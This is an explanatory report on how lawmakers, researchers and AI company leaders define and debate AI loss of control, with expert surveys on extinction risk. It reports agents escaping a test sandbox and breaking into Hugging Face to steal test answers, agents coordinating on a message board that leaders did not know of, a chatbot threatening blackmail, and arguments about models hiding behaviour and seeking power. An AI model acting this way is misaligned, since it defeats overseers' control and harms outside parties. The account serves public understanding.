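# AI loss of control in hearings, public statements and expert surveys

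## What does "loss of control" mean, and where do politicians hear about it?

Loss of control refers to the worry that people could build AI systems that they then cannot direct, correct or switch off. The worry is about as old as computing. Alan Turing, the statistician I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, all raised it. Since 2023, researchers and some executives of companies that build frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) have been making the case to legislators, who have to decide what to do about it. Those making the case often don't agree on what the phrase covers.

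### The definition

Perhaps the most widely backed definition of "loss of control" comes from the *International AI Safety Report*, an evidence review that governments initiated at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs it. In the second edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) apply the term when at least one general-purpose AI system is running "outside of anyone's control" and bringing it back would be "either extremely costly or impossible".

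The word "anyone's" excludes cases where someone other than the developer controls the AI. If a criminal gang steals a model and runs it, the developer has lost control but the gang has it, so this is theft and probably misuse. The condition about regaining control rules out failures that an operator can stop. For example, Bengio and colleagues recall an early version of a leading chatbot that told one user "I can blackmail you, I can threaten you, I can hack you". Nobody intended that output, but the company behind the chatbot could still change or withdraw it. The definition gives no figure for "extremely costly", and much of the argument over whether a given event counts is about how high the cost must be.

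Loss of control would require three conditions at once. AI systems would need capabilities such as hiding their behaviour from monitors, planning over long periods and resisting attempts to retake control. They would also have to tend to use those capabilities against the people in charge. And people would have to deploy them where they could do harm, which depends on how critical the surrounding systems are, what the AI can access and what it is permitted to do. An agent with access to cloud computing has opportunities to do harm that a customer-service chatbot lacks. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that existing systems showed only early signs of the capabilities, partly because agents lost track of long tasks. Five months later OpenAI's agents kept up an unauthorised operation for more than a week, so the point about long tasks is already out of date.

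All of this concerns *active* loss of control, in which AI systems undermine oversight. In a footnote, Bengio and colleagues set aside *passive* loss of control, in which people rely on AI for so many decisions that they no longer control the outcome, even if no system evades oversight. Elsewhere in the same report, they cite a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked with an AI system's suggestions and were less likely to correct a wrong one when doing so took extra effort. This is much less serious than a country being unable to run its courts or power grid without AI, but the habit is similar. Passive loss of control is awkward for lawmakers because it doesn't happen on a particular date and there is no incident for a company to report.

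### Misuse, misalignment and extinction

Loss of control, misuse, misalignment and extinction are distinct, though speakers often treat them as a single subject. A law aimed at one may do nothing about another.

Misuse means that a person uses an AI system to do harm, for instance to write malware or help make a weapon. Bengio and colleagues classify it separately from loss of control, which they consider a malfunction. But misuse could lead to loss of control if someone instructed a system to escape oversight, out of malice or from a belief that AI systems deserve to be free of human restrictions.

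Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals its developers or users did not intend. It can cause loss of control, but it is much more common than loss of control. Sometimes developers reward the wrong target. In one experiment, human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct, without making the answers correct more often. Sometimes a model learns the wrong goal from good training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place, and when they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. The agent was misaligned, but the researchers had not lost control of it. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) argue that a malfunction in a powerful, well-connected system could be enough to cause loss of control, even if researchers had solved alignment.

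Loss of control might end in extinction, though experts disagree on whether that is plausible. AI systems could escape control and do lasting damage but leave most people alive. Extinction could also happen without loss of control, for example through a pathogen that people designed with help from an AI that followed their instructions.

Those who fear such an ending sometimes give their p(doom), a personal estimate of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. It is a degree of belief, since there are no past cases from which to calculate a frequency. Estimates from different people are often not comparable. Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026) reports that speakers at a panel in the US Capitol in April 2026 discussed an estimate by Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist and Nobel laureate, who puts the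 odds of AI wiping out humanity at 10% to 20%. Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thought the risk "likely to be a lot higher than 20%". But Tegmark was estimating the collapse of civilisation, which is broader than extinction, and he assumed that AI development goes unregulated, which could raise the number on its own. Neither figure, as quoted, has a time span. P(doom) also combines different causes, so someone who fears engineered pandemics and someone who fears runaway agents can both answer 15%.

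In many warnings, recursive self-improvement is what would turn today's misbehaving models into systems nobody could stop. It means AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems, with less and less human involvement. A model helps design and train its successor, the successor does the same job faster and better, and people check a smaller share of the work each round. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, described to senators companies that put "AIs in charge of making the AIs that make the AIs", according to *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026). Progress could be so fast that dangerous capabilities arrive before researchers have methods for handling them, and a flaw in one generation might carry over to the next unnoticed. Loss of control is still not certain, because people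 could automate research and inspect it closely. Bengio and colleagues say only that such automation can accelerate loss-of-control scenarios.

### Why the definition is in dispute

Stix and colleagues, who work at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, looked for a definition that officials could act on and did not find one. Some researchers tie loss of control to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, while Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, requires only a "sufficiently capable machine". Some write of losing control and others of losing oversight, which seems a lower bar, since people can fail to watch a system that they could still stop. Definitions also differ on whether control can be recovered. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI does not treat loss of control as necessarily irreversible,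 whereas the 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* implied that there would be no clear way back. The 2026 edition's wording, which includes "extremely costly" alongside "impossible", seems somewhat closer to the European view. Legislators have put their own definitions into bills. Stix and colleagues found no help in older industries either. In aviation the phrase can mean an aircraft leaving its intended flight path, and in car safety a vehicle swerving off the driver's intended course.

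Their answer is a scale. Stix and colleagues took twelve scenarios from the literature and placed them by severity (how many people an event harms, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). They then drew three bands:

- *Deviation* covers events that cause some harm or inconvenience and that people can contain fairly easily. These fall below the level of economic damage at which US homeland-security officials treat something as a national-level event.
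- *Bounded loss of control* causes great damage, and containing it is difficult and perhaps very expensive, but possible.
- *Strict loss of control* is permanent and as severe as can be, with human extinction as the example.

The scale can help officials avoid calling every stray agent a loss of control, which Stix and colleagues fear would make the public stop listening to warnings. Its axes run from 0 to 100 in arbitrary units, with economic impact as a proxy for everything else, and Stix and colleagues acknowledge that the boundaries are inexact. A world in which AI systems can never be brought back under control but humanity survives fits awkwardly between the top two bands. They also leave out the gradual disempowerment of people, the closest thing to passive loss of control, because it is too uncertain.

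Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, make the more basic objection that writers on the subject rarely explain what control is before they discuss losing it. They define control as people's ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, whatever their power over any particular machine. They give the example of a farmer who has a great harvest but still goes hungry because he cannot cook. Control in this sense has four requirements. People must be able to set and revise goals. They need a working loop of sensing what is going on, deciding and intervening. They need enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way. The parts of the system they rely on must also have reasonably compatible goals. If any of these requirements is not met, people lose some control.

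This means humans can lose control without AI gaining any, if AI disrupts something they depend on, and that this can happen with AI far less capable than superintelligence. Chin and colleagues add that the potential for such losses has existed for a long time. Their account covers the passive form and raises the useful questions of who loses control and over what. But it is so broad that a legislator who asked whether loss of control is under way would have to be told that it is, to some degree, for some people, and that it was before modern AI. It would therefore be hard to turn into a duty to report incidents, and the narrower wording of Bengio and colleagues suits that purpose better.

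### The Hugging Face incident

These definitions can be applied to the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face reported the intrusion on 16 July, and on 21 July OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models were responsible. OpenAI was internally testing the models' hacking ability with some of its usual safeguards off, in an environment meant to keep the models away from the open internet. They got out and broke into Hugging Face's systems to find the answers to the test.

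Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, later told senators how many agents were involved. In Liu's account of the testimony, OpenAI launched about 10,000 agents, roughly 1,200 joined a shared message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in compromising Hugging Face. The joint investigation by METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, gives the same figures for agents on the message board and agents in the compromise, but reports that "tens of thousands" were launched, so the 10,000 is the least certain of these figures.

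People called the Hugging Face incident a loss of control mainly because no person had ordered the attack. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI described "dangerous actions that no human directed" and called the incident a "warning shot". 80,000 Hours, a careers and research organisation, went further in *'Warning shots' for AI*, arguing that "we are losing control of AI agents", though it granted that such incidents had not yet done significant damage.

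The incident does not meet the definition of loss of control in the *International AI Safety Report*, because OpenAI stopped the test runs and isolated the model mainly responsible. It looks like a deviation on the scale of Stix and colleagues. "Was this really running amok? No," the academic Alan Woodward told Scientific American. The narrower term "rogue deployment" fits better. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) had used it before the break-in for a set of agents that run autonomously without human knowledge, and had concluded that agents inside the leading companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal one. An internal OpenAI team had noticed some of the agents' messages in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not know that the message board existed.

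### Hearings, roundtables, briefings and panels

How far to trust a statement about loss of control depends partly on where the speaker made it. The most formal setting is the committee hearing, where witnesses give statements and answer questions on the record. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026), a guide to arranging witnesses, committee staff find candidates and often interview them, and the chair then usually sends a formal letter of invitation. Committees generally try to include a range of views but may invite only one side. In most Senate committees, the minority party can call its own witnesses for at least one day if a majority of the committee's minority members ask the chair before the hearing ends. Senators seldom invoke this rule because the two parties usually agree on the witness list informally.

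If someone refuses an invitation, the committee can issue a subpoena, a legal order to appear. Some committees let the chair and the senior minority member decide, and others require a majority vote. Subpoenas are most common in investigations. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, declined an invitation to a subcommittee hearing on the Hugging Face incident in September 2026, according to its chairman, Senator Josh Hawley. The hearing went ahead without Altman.

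The Congressional Research Service covers what happens in the room in a companion guide to testimony, also titled *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026). Witnesses generally hand in written testimony at least a day ahead, and committees seldom limit its length. Many do limit the spoken statement, so what the cameras record is a shortened version. Senators then ask questions, commonly alternating between the parties, and some committees allow each senator five minutes per witness until everyone present has had a turn. Further questions may follow in writing. Any senator may put a witness under oath, but committees rarely bother when the subject is legislation; sworn testimony belongs more to investigations and confirmations. If the hearing is public, the committee must post a transcript or recording within 21 business days. (These are Senate rules. The House and other countries' parliaments have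 their own.)

In a five-minute round of questions, a senator can ask a witness for a p(doom), but the witness barely has time to explain what the number is a probability of. Witnesses who offer definitions and caveats are more likely to do so in their written testimony, which far fewer people read.

Committees can also hold a roundtable, a looser discussion between members and experts, which may leave no full public record. A briefing is often more private. On 16 September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, held one for senators of both parties with Hinton, Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* gave the planned length as one hour. Senators at a closed session can ask elementary questions without an audience, but everyone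 else has to rely on what the participants choose to share. Three days later Cirrone (2026), in *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon*, relied largely on Tegmark, one of the speakers, to describe the new mood in Washington.

A single senator can also hold a public event that looks much like a hearing, as Sanders did with the April panel where Tegmark gave that estimate. The organisers streamed about 75 minutes of it live from the Capitol, and two Chinese experts, Zeng Yi and Xue Lan, joined Tegmark and the Montreal researcher David Krueger over the internet. No opposing party had a right to call witnesses. All four speakers agreed that warnings like Hinton's were not overstated, but this is poor evidence of how experts in general divide, because one convener picked the guests. Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026) reported that Treasury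 Secretary Scott Bessent and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen attacked Sanders for including scientists from China.

Journalists do not always distinguish between these settings. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, announced the September session as a "bipartisan hearing", while IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, described it as a "closed-door session". A public hearing would have left a transcript or recording that anyone could check.

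## What have researchers and company leaders signed or said in public?

Unlike a closed briefing, an open letter leaves a public record of its exact words that anyone can check years later, but readers can't ask the signers what they meant. Organisers also look for wording that many people will accept, so a letter is often vaguer than what some of its signers believe.

### Seven joint statements

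| Statement | Who signed | Main point |
|---|---|---|
| Open letter on AI research, January 2015 | Over 150 at first, including Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Stuart Russell | Losing control is possible, so fund research on it |
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Over 30,000, including Yoshua Bengio, Russell and Musk | Stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Hundreds at release, including Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind | Extinction is a risk and should be a global priority |
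| Call for red lines, September 2025 | Over 200 public figures and 70 organisations | Governments should agree on international limits by the end of 2026 |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Over 50,000, including five Nobel laureates | Prohibit superintelligence until there is scientific consensus and public support |
| Pro-Human AI Declaration, March 2026 | About 40 organisations, including unions, religious groups and campaigners | Keep humans in charge of AI |
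| Pacing the Frontier, July 2026 | 1,134 AI company employees on the first day | Build the tools that could slow AI development |

Where signers of these letters describe the danger, they write "could", "may" or "real risk". The numbers have come from individuals.

The 2015 letter was the mildest. Max Tegmark circulated it, hoping to find common ground between people who feared superintelligence and people such as the computer scientist Oren Etzioni, who thought the press was maligning the field. Loss of control came up near the end of a 12-page companion document as a topic for study ("we could one day lose control of AI systems"), so a researcher who thought it very unlikely could still sign.

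In March 2023 the signers of an open letter asked, "Should we risk loss of control of our civilization?" They called on laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. No laboratory stopped. Sam Altman complained that the letter lacked "most technical nuance about where we need the pause", and Bill Gates doubted that asking one group to pause would solve much. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has warned about AI for decades, wanted an indefinite pause. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies the harm AI does today, thought the letter was sensationalist.

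The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, the shortest of the seven statements, came two months later. David Krueger, who later spoke on Senator Sanders's April 2026 panel, had proposed a single sentence that people with different views could sign. The statement put "the risk of extinction from AI" in the same class as pandemics and nuclear war. It included no probability, date or policy, and the signers did not specify whether they feared misuse or loss of control. Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed it, though none of them signed the earlier pause letter or the later call to prohibit superintelligence. TIME noted that no Meta employees signed the statement.

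The 2025 statements went further. The red-lines call was for an international agreement with a deadline. The October text, as reproduced in the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, demands a "prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until most scientists agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports the project. This would shift the burden of proof to developers, who would have to show safety before building. The demand includes no estimate of the danger, so a signer need only think that nobody has shown safety yet.

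*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) is notable mostly for the range of its endorsers, which include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and the Institute for Family Studies. Their shared cause is keeping humans in charge, which covers jobs and children as well as runaway agents. The endorsements are therefore weak evidence of what these groups think about extinction, though they better support the claim that worry about control had spread beyond computer science.

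The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that Tegmark chairs, organised the 2015 letter, the pause letter and the October 2025 statement, and lists the declaration among its own projects. The seven are therefore not independent signs of growing agreement.

### Pacing the Frontier

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI took responsibility for the Hugging Face break-in, employees of the leading AI companies warned in a public statement of "a real risk" that AI would advance "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems", because companies might soon automate AI research. Their warning is closer to the *International AI Safety Report*'s definition of loss of control than anything in the earlier letters.

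The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to build "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They reasoned that each company and country is under too much competitive pressure to slow down alone, and that the world has no way to slow down together.

akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the list that day in *Pacing the Frontier*. It has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. The programmer Simon Willison later gave the total as 1,324. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), quotes a count by Andrew Trask that compared signatures with LinkedIn headcounts. By that count, about 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's AI staff. These percentages don't measure opinion among researchers,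 since the headcounts presumably include many people who do no research, and people who didn't sign may not have seen the statement or may have feared for their jobs.

Among the senior signatories, Fortune (2026) listed Amodei and several other Anthropic cofounders, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. Musk's AI company was notably absent. OpenAI and Anthropic themselves endorsed the statement, and Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its language (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026).

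The signers agreed on little beyond the text. Dean Ball, of OpenAI, wrote that he did not know whether slowing down would ever be necessary, but that having no plan for it would be negligent. His colleague Micah Carroll thought the world might soon want "an indefinite ban on AI development", while another OpenAI employee who signed opposed any stop.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, thought the wording was too soft. He found the opening line, that a better future "is not guaranteed", an odd way to describe a field whose experts put the chance of it destroying civilisation anywhere from 2% to above 90%. Engineers would close a bridge if they disagreed that much about its safety. He also objected to "emerging risks", which a legislator could take to mean hacking incidents and a signer could take to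 mean the end of humanity. thezvi agreed that the phrase was deliberately ambiguous, but defended it as necessary to get so many senior people to sign. That defence is reasonable, but the ambiguity means that lawmakers cannot tell from the list how many signers fear extinction.

### Coxon and Hubinger

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and explained why on X. He had spent three years working on pretraining, the first large stage of building a language model, at OpenAI and then Anthropic. Much of the argument that followed was about what he wrote and one reply to it.

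Coxon wrote that his two employers were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" and that "Neither company is acting responsibly". In his best-known sentence, he wrote of his colleagues, "The people building AI earnestly believe that it could kill us all". He said this could happen "by the end of the decade" and added, "This is not a marketing stunt." Coxon says executives and senior researchers tone down their language for the press and admit to fear in private.

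Taken literally, Coxon's warning was a report of what other people believe is possible, and he gave no probability. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us All by 2030* quotes him telling CNN that "Right now there's no risk of extinction", because current models could hack systems and damage infrastructure but could not outsmart humanity. He feared a later system that improves itself faster than people can supervise it. He thought the companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure of the race, though he did not call it fake, as Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. He also thought private companies should not be making such a decision alone.

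Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), answered the next day. "Jacob is correct here", he wrote, "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He believed Anthropic was "trying its best", but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and that the company was "not clearly on track to" solve it.

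The number is a minimum, and it is Hubinger's own estimate. The "we" in the sentence before it covers only the belief that extinction could happen. His estimate runs to about 2036, several years past Coxon's. It covers the death of all humans but not a permanent loss of control that people survive. He did not separate misalignment from misuse or say what he was assuming about regulation. Paraphrases tend to make such remarks stronger. Stanciuc, for instance, described Hubinger as admitting that Anthropic was not on a path to a plan, which is stronger than "not clearly on track".

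### Christiano, Selsam and Robinson

Paul Christiano co-invented reinforcement learning from human feedback, the technique of training models on people's ratings, and had headed safety at the US government's main AI agency. On 9 September 2026, he wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that there was now "a meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to make that risk acceptable.

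Raj's *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks* sets out Christiano's argument in steps. The first is recursive self-improvement, in which six months of fully automated AI research might bring more algorithmic progress than the nearly ten years since the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. Training by reward can also teach agents to gather power and hide what they are doing, and a sudden jump in ability would make these tendencies harder to correct and far more dangerous. The first step is the least certain, as Christiano admitted, and he put full automation anywhere from several months to several years away.

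In a series of public lectures in November, he said the chance of an AI takeover would be "something like a coin flip" if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could. He also gave a "maybe 20 percent" chance that, within a year, misalignment would stop people living normally because they were dead, enslaved or caught in the collateral damage. The first figure assumes a policy he hopes nobody will follow, and the second covers only one year and includes outcomes other than extinction, so neither is directly comparable with Hubinger's. Christiano made clear in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) that he was not speaking for OpenAI's board and that he thought companies should probably slow down now.

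Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved" in One Year*, asked why anyone who believed this would keep serving the company. Christiano had explained in September that OpenAI could significantly reduce the risk if it rose to the occasion. His reason is coherent, but almost any insider could give it.

Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher who also helped develop Lean, a language for checking mathematical proofs, doubted that pacing would be enough. In his *Personal Statement on AI Risk*, he argued that models are becoming so aware of their circumstances that researchers can no longer learn how they would behave unwatched. He also argued that models often pick up unintended goals in training and go to extremes to reach them, and that the power to overrule humanity would give them more ways to do so. If models ever got that power, he wrote, "they will probably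 do something extreme and destroy humanity in the process". He gave no probability that they will get it.

If a well-behaved model might only be performing for its testers, as Selsam argues, good test results stop counting as evidence of safety, and no future experiment of that kind could prove him wrong. He acknowledged this problem, and he bases his argument on bad behaviour that researchers have already recorded, including the agent swarms of 2026. He accepted that basic precautions could have prevented those attacks, but he thought nobody would have predicted that agents would sacrifice themselves for the group.

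David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, also resigned in the autumn. He called his protest "something of a cliché", since so many colleagues had left before him. According to thezvi, in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, he worried more about the companies' carelessness with ordinary risks than about extinction, and thought new rules would not help without a change in culture. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, gathered more testimonials on video.

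### Amodei's essay and the replies

On the weekend after Coxon resigned, Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay that went beyond the statement he had signed in July. "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models," he wrote. He gave two reasons. First, AI systems had begun helping to build their successors, and progress had been drastically faster since about the summer. Second, although the Hugging Face incident did little damage, he feared that an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months, using a persistent network of hijacked computers.

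He proposed three steps:

1. Companies give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, so that they can check whether safety promises are kept. Anthropic committed to this straight away.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government help where the law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, with some way of verifying compliance.

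None of this would halt training. Amodei also explained why he had thought a pause made little sense in 2023. He said models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone much, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026 he thought the models were worth studying and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. This is a real argument for opposing the pause letter then and supporting a slowdown now, though it was also convenient for his company, which spent the intervening years catching up with its rivals.

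Altman agreed the same week that "we need to pace the frontier" and said OpenAI would also take in outside evaluators, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Musk replied "Dario is right", according to the same outlet's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. He added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could hold new capabilities back from the public. This was a small concession, because the danger Amodei describes comes from AI that companies use internally to build more AI. Google, Hassabis's company, began cooperating on safety with OpenAI and Anthropic that autumn, according to RMF24's *„Nie odpowiadasz przed rządami". Bot AI napisał manifest, który zaniepokoił ekspertów*.

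Company leaders described the current state of recursive self-improvement (RSI) somewhat differently. Amodei wrote that it was "starting to happen" across the industry. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* quotes OpenAI's view that "Fully autonomous RSI is not happening today" and that nobody should pursue it until it is safe. The two statements are compatible because people still direct the work, but a lawmaker who heard only one would have a different sense of urgency depending on which it was.

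In November, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk of disaster from building AI depends on how carefully developers train, test and hold back their models, rather than being fixed like the odds of a dice roll. On that view, a figure like Hubinger's reflects current practice and would change if developers changed how they work.

### The autumn's quarrels with Anthropic

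By then Anthropic was itself the target of an open letter. On 18 November the Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) announced a statement whose signers included the psychologist Steven Pinker, the historian Rutger Bregman, the xAI cofounder Igor Babuschkin and the Hugging Face cofounder Thomas Wolf. "We must curb Anthropic's political influence and reject its reckless bid for technological dominance," they wrote.

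The institute argued that Anthropic's conduct contradicts its warnings, and Tegmark accused the company of wearing "two faces". In 2023 Anthropic warned that using AI in AI research could speed up catastrophic risks while, according to a leaked presentation, pitching investors an algorithm for "AI self-teaching". In 2026 it dropped promises to pause unsafe development. It also disclosed in its filing for a stock market listing that its model Claude writes over 90% of its code. The institute also quoted Hubinger's 10% figure as evidence against his own employer.

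This is a campaign document and leaves out points in Anthropic's defense, such as the embedded evaluators. Two of the prominent signers have ties to companies that compete or deal with Anthropic. Still, most of its specific claims are about published documents and press reports, which anyone can check, and the change to Anthropic's pause commitment is hard to reconcile with an essay about slowing down.

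Axios reported on 25 November that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Handing over power deliberately would be a passive loss of control. Altman and Alexandr Wang, who runs Meta's AI work, both said humans should stay in charge, without naming Anthropic. Amodei told critics it was "absurd" to suggest that he wanted to surrender human free will, and distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task such as driving a car.

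### Are the warnings marketing, or a bid for friendly rules?

Critics have questioned signers' motives since the first letters. After the extinction statement of 2023, Gebru objected to hearing about the dangers of AI from the "same people who have poured billions of dollars into these companies". Musk signed the pause letter that spring and announced his own AI company, xAI, less than four months later.

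Some critics say that warnings about AI help companies attract investors, because a product that might end the world must be powerful. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public in 2026, which fit this reading. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that Anthropic was boasting of a $30 trillion market while its chief executive called for restraint. Quartz had already described an earlier Amodei essay as partly a "positioning statement".

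The hype theory fits Coxon badly. He told Axios that he left after four months, two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all' gave up his equity to leave Anthropic*. He had nothing to gain from a higher valuation of Anthropic, though he had worked at OpenAI for much longer and the remark does not cover any shares he may hold there. He also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor, which limits his evidence. Hubinger kept his job, so he gave up less. But "we do not yet have a plan" is an odd statement to publicize before a share sale, and the company's opponents were quoting him within weeks. The theory also does not easily explain the warnings from Hinton and Bengio, who do not run AI companies, or the 2015 letter, which is older than OpenAI and Anthropic.

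Another suspicion is that the companies want rules that suit them. Talking Points Memo's *Trying to Make Sense of the AI Experts* argues that a regulated slowdown would more or less freeze the leading companies' advantage and let them sell ordinary products while spending less on costly research before going public. Amodei's own essay offers some support for this, as he promises time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". Rules on open models could help the same companies. Willison observed that Anthropic had not signed a July letter defending models that anyone can download. Amodei denied ever wanting a ban on them but called for a crackdown on rivals who train their models on the outputs of other companies' models.

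So the interest is real and bears on which rules lawmakers should accept, but it doesn't settle whether the danger is real. The article in Talking Points Memo scorns a "rationalist" subculture that it says spends its time imagining extinctions, but it grants that agents keep doing things their makers neither predicted nor wanted. Newton (2026), in *The AI warnings are coming from inside the lab*, called the companies "lousy messengers" but said it would be foolish to ignore them. Karpf concluded that even a sincere Amodei should not set the pace, because an industry should not police itself. That objection seems to me stronger than the accusation of bad faith, since it holds whether or not Amodei means what he writes.

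The companies' next model releases are weaker evidence than they seem of whether their leaders' warnings were sincere. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September, days before Altman agreed that the frontier needed pacing. Google and Meta followed in October with Argon and Wonder. A company that was bluffing would have launched those models, but so would a frightened one that expected its rivals to launch anyway, which is the problem Coxon and the July signers described. Unilateral steps that require some sacrifice are better evidence. Admitting outside evaluators is one such step, though it requires a smaller sacrifice than delaying a model.

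On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI business, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, Business Today reported. Amodei had already written that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. Two weeks before the suit, the sponsors of three state AI laws urged the laboratories to work together on the pace of AI development, calling this probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. The New York State Assembly (2026) published their letter.

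The lawsuit's claims are allegations, and they are hard to reconcile with the charge that the leaders' talk of slowing down was marketing. If it was only talk, the subscribers lost nothing by it. If the leaders did agree to hold back products, they were doing more than advertising, and a court would have to decide whether competitors may make such an agreement without a government's permission.

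## Do AI experts agree on how likely loss of control is?

AI experts disagree. In the largest surveys, the typical AI researcher gives a 5% or 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction or something about as bad, but individual answers range from 0% to at least 50%. People who work on AI safety give much higher estimates than AI researchers in general, while some well-known scientists think there is almost no danger.

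Coxon, Hubinger and Christiano chose to speak up, and the press quoted them because their statements were alarming, so their numbers are a poor guide to the rest of the field. Surveys also reach people who would never publish a resignation letter. But the best-known ones ask about extinction or permanent disempowerment, usually from any cause, rather than loss of control as the *International AI Safety Report* defines it. That leaves out a loss of control that people reverse at enormous expense, and it includes a pandemic that terrorists start with an AI system's help.

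### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. For the 2023 round, it wrote to about 20,000 people who had recently published in six leading journals and conferences, and 2,778 replied. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) calls it the largest survey of its kind.

Respondents each saw one of three versions of the main question, which the software picked at random. Each version asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", but the versions differed in the cause or the time span:

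- From "future AI advances", with no time limit: median 5%.
- From the same cause, within the next 100 years: median 5%.
- From "human inability to control future advanced AI systems": median 10%.

The version about control is the survey question closest to loss of control, and it received the highest estimate. This is logically inconsistent, because extinction caused by people's inability to control AI is one kind of extinction caused by AI, so it can't be more likely than the whole category. Different people answered each version, so nobody contradicted themselves. The most likely explanation is that naming a cause makes an outcome easier to imagine.

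The press usually quotes the version of the question that specifies neither a cause nor a time limit. That version drew 1,321 answers, with a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which reused the question. The mean is three times the median because a minority gave very high numbers.

*AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* also asked respondents to imagine machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100% among five outcomes for humanity. Across 2,704 answers, the median for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was 5% and the mean was 9%. The mean for "extremely good" was 23%, more than twice the mean for "extremely bad". About 68% of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of that group still gave the extremely bad outcome at least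 5%.

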